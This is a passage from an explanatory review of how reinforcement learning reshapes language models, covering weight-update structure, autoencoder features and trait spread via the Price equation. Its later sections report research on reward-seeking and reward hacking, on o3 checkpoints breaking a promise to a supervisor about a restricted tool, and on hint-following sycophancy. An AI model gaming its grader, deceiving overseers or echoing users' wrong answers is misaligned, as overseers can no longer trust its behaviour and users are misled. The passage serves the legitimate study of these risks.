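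The discarded directions seemed to matter more outside mathematics. After Ye and colleagues reduced a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model to its leading directions, its score fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on an instruction-following test and from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety test. Most of the other models also lost accuracy, although one that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning improved greatly on safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve other abilities. But their experiment also stretched the remaining direction, which could have caused some of the damage.

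They also derive a possible reason for low-rank structure. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the input vector multiplied by a vector of desired output changes, which is a rank-1 matrix. Training averages many such matrices, and the average has low rank only if the matrices point in similar directions. The same formula applies to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning differs.

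### Why updates look sparse

Reinforcement learning also appears to leave many weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released models with their starting points. They found that 36–92% of the stored weights were the same after reinforcement learning, versus 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

Much of this apparent sparsity comes from bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that also affected clipping. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, the AdamW optimiser would need roughly 30 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far, even if the software adds up the steps at higher precision. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and they cite a study in which 32-bit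 storage also removed most of it.

In one layer, five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms made visible changes to overlapping sets of weights. Two runs shared about 58% of the positions that either had changed, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Precision may contribute to this overlap too, because bfloat16 records smaller changes for smaller weights, and all five runs began with the same small weights.

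Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing principal weights, the entries that contribute most to the strongest singular directions of the original matrix. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding of a leading direction in the change itself, because that direction can differ from the original matrix's strongest directions.

Reinforcement learning also left the original singular values almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed them more. The difference in update size alone could explain much of this, since Zhu and colleagues show that no singular value can change by more than the size of the update. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the average update was 0.01 for DAPO and 10.75 for supervised fine-tuning.

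Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the pretrained weights. To test this, they rotated some layers without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap between updates in those layers fell to chance. They call this strong causal evidence, but rotation also changes what each position in the matrix represents, so the overlap would probably fall even if training made an equivalent change. In a more informative second experiment, training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training. Training only the top half of the principal weights slowed learning the most.

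### Features followed through training

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break or an arithmetic sign. Two separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so their results are hard to compare.

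*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* solves this problem by training one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints. The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the model's output. Features for arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became stronger, while those for the objects in a problem, units and connecting text became weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, agreed more on which features to weaken than on which to strengthen, so it may be easier to predict what a model will stop doing than what it will do more.

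These observations are correlational, so the researchers also added the strengthened features directly to the base model's activations. They scored answers strictly, requiring the correct answer in the required format, and leniently, ignoring the format:

| Version | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
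| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, and adding random directions didn't have the same effect. Short training had therefore mostly taught the model to format answers so the checker could parse them. The differences in lenient accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance.

Longer training may have raised accuracy more. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the gain would be 13 problems, with a standard error of about 7.

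The researchers separately identified a group of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features barely changed it. The trained model therefore depends on these features for arithmetic, but the base model may too, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created them. Forcing them to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a response in the trained model but faded in the base model. Activating them by a fixed amount may not reproduce a computation that has to change from step to step.

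The autoencoder also left about 52% of the variation in activations unexplained, so it could have missed an important new feature. The removal experiments gave clear results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion.

### Whether a small change means nothing new

Getting a base model to use an ability is better evidence that the ability already existed. In the autoencoder study, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed 29 GSM8K problems when it always chose the most likely token, but solved them within 64 attempts when it sampled randomly. With random sampling, it was right on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems and solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. The model could solve these problems fairly easily, so the result is weak evidence about the harder problems at the centre of the pass@k dispute.

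Cai and colleagues gave a base model the first 20 tokens (roughly one sentence) of answers from its rank-1 version and let it continue. The base model came close to the fully trained model's accuracy. This is causal evidence that it could already carry out much of the reasoning once it had a good start.

Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on easy problems. In the autoencoder study, the examples raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. That gap may reflect a new ability gained in training, or an existing one that a few examples don't bring out.

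The size and rank of an update can't show whether training strengthened an old method or assembled a new one. If a model has 250 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, rank-1 changes to all of them have about two million adjustable numbers, which can store about 33 million bits at 16 bits each. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout, so even the 5.3 million rollouts in the R1-Zero run could supply no more than 5.3 million bits. A low-rank update could therefore store all the information from the rewards in either case.

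A new procedure may also need few new parts. In the grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the model already knew the individual contractions and learned to combine them into single steps. Singular value decomposition of that model's weights would test this directly. If the model could still perform the new steps with only the leading direction kept, a rank-1 change could not be evidence that a model had learned nothing new.

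## Traits that spread without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole successful responses, including parts that had nothing to do with the reward. If these responses often share a turn of phrase, a habit of agreeing with the user or an active internal feature, training makes that property more common. Animal breeders see the same effect. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

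*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology to such side effects in language models. A trait is any measurable property of a response or of the activations that produce it. A trait hitchhikes when the reward doesn't target it but it still spreads or declines because training moves probability between responses.

### The Price equation

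Let P(y) be the probability of response y before an update, and let s(y) be its trait score, for example 1 if the response has a certain habit and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score, Σ P(y) s(y). The update multiplies each response's probability by a weight, ω(y) = P′(y) / P(y), where P′ is the new probability. The weights average 1 under P because the new probabilities sum to 1.

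The update may also change the score of a given response, by an amount Δs. Writing E for an average over the old policy, the change in the trait level is

T′ − T = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

Since E[ω] = 1, the last term equals E[ω] E[s], so

T′ − T = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] + E[ωΔs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the update favours responses with the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the trait itself. It is zero for any property of the text, because the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score for that property.

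In the running example, suppose that only method A has some habit, such as restating the question first. One update lifts the success rate from 0.36 to 0.50 and scales all the correct responses by the same factor:

| Response | Has the habit | Before | Weight ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | Yes | 0.300 | 1.39 | 0.417 |
| Method B | No | 0.050 | 1.39 | 0.069 |
| Method C | No | 0.010 | 1.39 | 0.014 |
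| Wrong answers | No | 0.640 | 0.78 | 0.500 |

The covariance is 0.30 × 1.389 − 0.30 = 0.117, so the habit rises from 0.30 to 0.417 without earning anything. For proportional updates like this one, the covariance simplifies to

(rise in success rate) × (habit's share of right responses − its share of wrong ones)

Here that is 0.14 × (0.833 − 0) = 0.117. If every wrong answer also had the habit, it would be more common among failures than among successes, and the same update would lower its frequency from 0.94 to 0.917. Abdulsalam and colleagues' formula for GRPO also compares successes with failures in this way.

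Narrowing strengthens the effect. When the success rate reaches 90%, A's probability is 0.887 under plain gradient ascent but would be 0.75 with proportional updates. Losing B and C therefore adds 0.137 to the habit's frequency, beyond the increase from removing errors.

Sequence entropy is also a trait level, with s(y) = −ln P(y). This score changes with the policy, so both selection and transmission contribute to the change in entropy. The transmission term equals minus the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. In the example, entropy falls by 0.275 nats, 0.234 from selection and 0.041 from transmission. For very small updates, the transmission term is negligible and the selection term reduces to the covariance formula that Yu and colleagues tested on logged runs.

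### Traits in a table of responses

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, and it has no reward term. Experiments can't test it, but they can show which traits change and whether a practical number of samples is enough to measure the covariance.

Soubki and colleagues began with a case small enough to calculate exactly. Their policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a yes-or-no trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no response had at the start could not spread.

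The direction in which a trait changes can therefore depend on what the starting model does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines stubbornness, the tendency to stay with a familiar action after it fails, in small language models playing a puzzle game. The models were trained from scratch on games by a player who weighed prior beliefs against evidence in the mathematically correct way. Before reinforcement learning, they switched actions after a failure about as often as this player did. Training on outcomes made them switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't, but only if they already tried the right action often enough for it to succeed during training.

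### Learning to follow a hint

In their second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and control runs had no hints. Each run had 100 updates on 16 new questions, with eight responses per question, and each condition had three runs with different random seeds.

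They then measured how much a wrong hint influenced the model. Each of 512 test questions came in two versions with different wrong hints. The score was how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. This design avoids counting a model as sycophantic just because it tends to answer B.

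Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. At the end of training, wrong hints had almost no influence on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on the control group.

The number of options helps explain the divide. Guessing among four answers earns an average reward of 0.25, while copying a hint earns an average equal to the hint's accuracy. Copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is therefore no better than guessing, but copying one that is right 50% of the time doubles the reward. Correct arithmetic would earn full reward in every condition, but this very small model was prompted to answer with a single letter, so it had little opportunity to work out the answer. A model that could do the sums reliably might have gained less from copying.

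Copying the hint also differs from a fox's floppy ears, because copying a good hint directly earned reward in training, even though the reward function doesn't refer to hints. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a shortcut that earns reward and keep using it after it stops working. It is weaker evidence about traits that merely accompany success, which the table experiment tested directly, though only in an artificial setting.

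The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over seeds. To estimate each covariance, the researchers sampled responses before an update and compared each response's probability before and after it. They didn't use the rewards in this calculation.

### Internal features

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO updates on GSM8K. A feature's score for each response was its highest activation at any token. Before training, the researchers chose the five features with the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about 0.26), the five with the strongest negative correlations (about −0.38), and five with almost no correlation.

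Training can change an internal feature's score even when the text stays the same, which would add a transmission term. To prevent this, the researchers read the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it. A given response then produced the same feature scores throughout training, so any change in the average score had to come from the model writing different responses.

Across the three runs, the estimated and observed changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02 (a perfect match would give 1 for both). Soubki and colleagues call the estimates predictions, but each uses the policy from after the update, so the close match mainly shows that their sampling was accurate.

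The direction of change is a more informative result because it could have turned out differently. Features that were positively correlated with reward before training generally became stronger, negatively correlated ones generally became weaker, and neutral ones stayed close to their starting levels overall. All of them levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The initial correlation therefore helped predict the direction of the change, but not its size or how long it continued.

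### Accounting and forecasting

Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as an accounting method. It attributes past changes to selection or transmission. Forecasting a whole training run would also require a rule for how the policy and the correlations will change, which the equation doesn't supply.

The models had at most 2 billion parameters, and their responses were limited to 16 tokens for the hints and 256 for the features. Longer responses make the covariance harder to estimate, because small changes in token probabilities multiply along the text. If ln ω were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the weights would have an average of 1 but a standard deviation of about 90. Even with 1,000 samples, the estimate of that average would have a standard error of nearly 3. Comparing checkpoints that are closer together reduces the problem but requires more checkpoints.

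Freezing the early layers may also be impractical in ordinary training. If those layers aren't frozen, a model can start to represent the same concept in a different direction, and a score based on the old direction would then change even if the concept didn't.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for an unwanted trait that can be scored, but they did not test this. In the running example, if only method A has the habit, the penalty could have the side effect of discouraging method A itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, the trait penalty divides the ideal policy's odds of using A rather than B by exp(trait penalty/β). At β = 0.1, a trait penalty of 0.1 would reduce those odds from 6 to about 2.2, unless the policy learned to use method A without the habit.

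### Toy models of reward-seeking

AI safety researchers are especially concerned about a trait they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the program or model that scores its responses, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which a model can do without any concept of a grader, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

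When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a faithful one can give identical responses, so the reward doesn't favor either. In 2026, the research group Geodesic published a toy model of this situation, in which a policy chooses among three motives. One usually fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but one of them leads to bad behavior in situations outside training. Since the two successful motives get the same reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes more likely relative to the other, just as method A does relative to method B. Runs that started with different mixtures of motives looked identical in training and diverged only in the new situations.

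Geodesic also considered a case with unequal rewards, in which a faithful attempt succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, and a hack always gets a reward of 1. Suppose the policy starts with 10% faithful attempts, 1% hacks and 89% useless responses, for an average reward of 0.09. Under plain gradient ascent, the score of faithful attempts rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, and the score of hacks rises at 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009. The policy therefore learns to make faithful attempts first, although hacks get a higher reward.

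The lead is temporary. Once the policy makes 99% faithful attempts and 1% hacks, the average reward is 0.802, so a faithful attempt has an advantage of −0.002 and a hack has +0.198. Hacking then becomes more common, slowly at first because it is rare. Geodesic notes that with exact updates, this model always ends at the highest reward if training continues for long enough. A good starting point would protect a run only if training stopped before hacking took over or if sampling almost never produced a hack.

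The results follow from the toy model's assumptions, and Geodesic says they don't prove that real language models behave this way. The toy model has only one task and treats a motive as a choice from a short list. Geodesic points to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on mixtures of behaviours before reinforcement learning and saw similar selection, but they had built those mixtures deliberately.

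A forum post from the same year, *Physics of RL*, adds the variety of training tasks. It sorts rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that use a local method, meaning one specific to the task. Besides the starting probability of reward-seeking, three quantities decide which kind wins:

- **Skill gap:** how much more often reward-seeking rollouts succeed at the start.
- **Learnability:** how quickly each kind of rollout gets better with practice.
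- **Transfer:** how much practice on one task helps on another.

On a single task, reward-seeking can beat a local method if it starts with a higher success rate and the local method doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. Transfer matters more when there are many tasks. A trick for one programming test may be useless on the next, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards could help on both. If reward-seeking transfers at least as well as local methods and starts with an advantage in skill, adding tasks makes it more likely to win.

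According to the post, a greater variety of tasks can also compensate for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. In its example, each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to take over by a roughly constant factor. Simulations in which tasks differed in difficulty and similarity gave a similar pattern.

These conclusions depend on some doubtful assumptions. One is that getting better at a task by local methods doesn't help a reward-seeking rollout on the same task, even though a rollout that identifies what the grader rewards still has to write the program. The post itself calls this assumption unrealistic. One reader objected that the model also leaves out the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. The same reader added that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so variety could favour useful general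 skills just as much.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report testing it on several training pipelines and models. They want to give researchers common ground for testing arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework doesn't by itself show that reward-seeking will become dominant in a large training run.

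Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* conjectures that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favour equally, and that none of them is certain to arise. It adds that some training techniques may make well-behaved motives nearly as successful.

### Measuring reward-seeking in a training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reward-seeking grew during a large training run. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained the model's abilities without safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3.

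Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable test for reward-seeking. In evaluations designed to elicit it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader. Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test and answer accordingly.

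The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

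(rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

The second copy is needed because documents about a behaviour can make it more common just by mentioning it often. Making the grader's wishes conflict with another authority's also helps rule out the possibility that the model simply assumes the user wants whatever the grader wants.

The most striking results come from a test in which a model must promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per condition:

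| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between the gaps. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so testing only under that belief would have suggested that training had made the model more honest.

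Tests of coding style are evidence against another explanation, that the late checkpoint was better at absorbing the documents. Over 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues compared pairs of authorities on neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The average gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during training, though the amount varied by evaluation. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected those pairs too.

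The researchers also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the authority it was trained to please. Redwood Research had trained another version of the same model to reward-hack, and its grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

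Højmark and colleagues measured an increase in the grader gap in one run, but not its cause. The Price equation can't be applied directly to the gap, because the gap compares two specially fine-tuned copies of a model and so has no value for a single response. A researcher could score each training rollout for visible reasoning about the grader and calculate the equation's covariance term from one checkpoint to the next. That would show how much selection contributed, but it would miss any reward-seeking that doesn't appear in the text.

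The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that it did not replicate when the same method was applied to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning changed the average diversity of Olmo 3's answers only slightly, so its RLVR stage may have been too light to produce a clear effect. The variety of tasks, the starting model or details of the fine-tuning could also explain the difference, and one attempted replication on a different model can't distinguish between these explanations.

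The measured level of a trait also depends on the test prompts, because it is an average over them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading, benchmarks or hacking. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Test prompts that didn't mention graders would not have shown this change.
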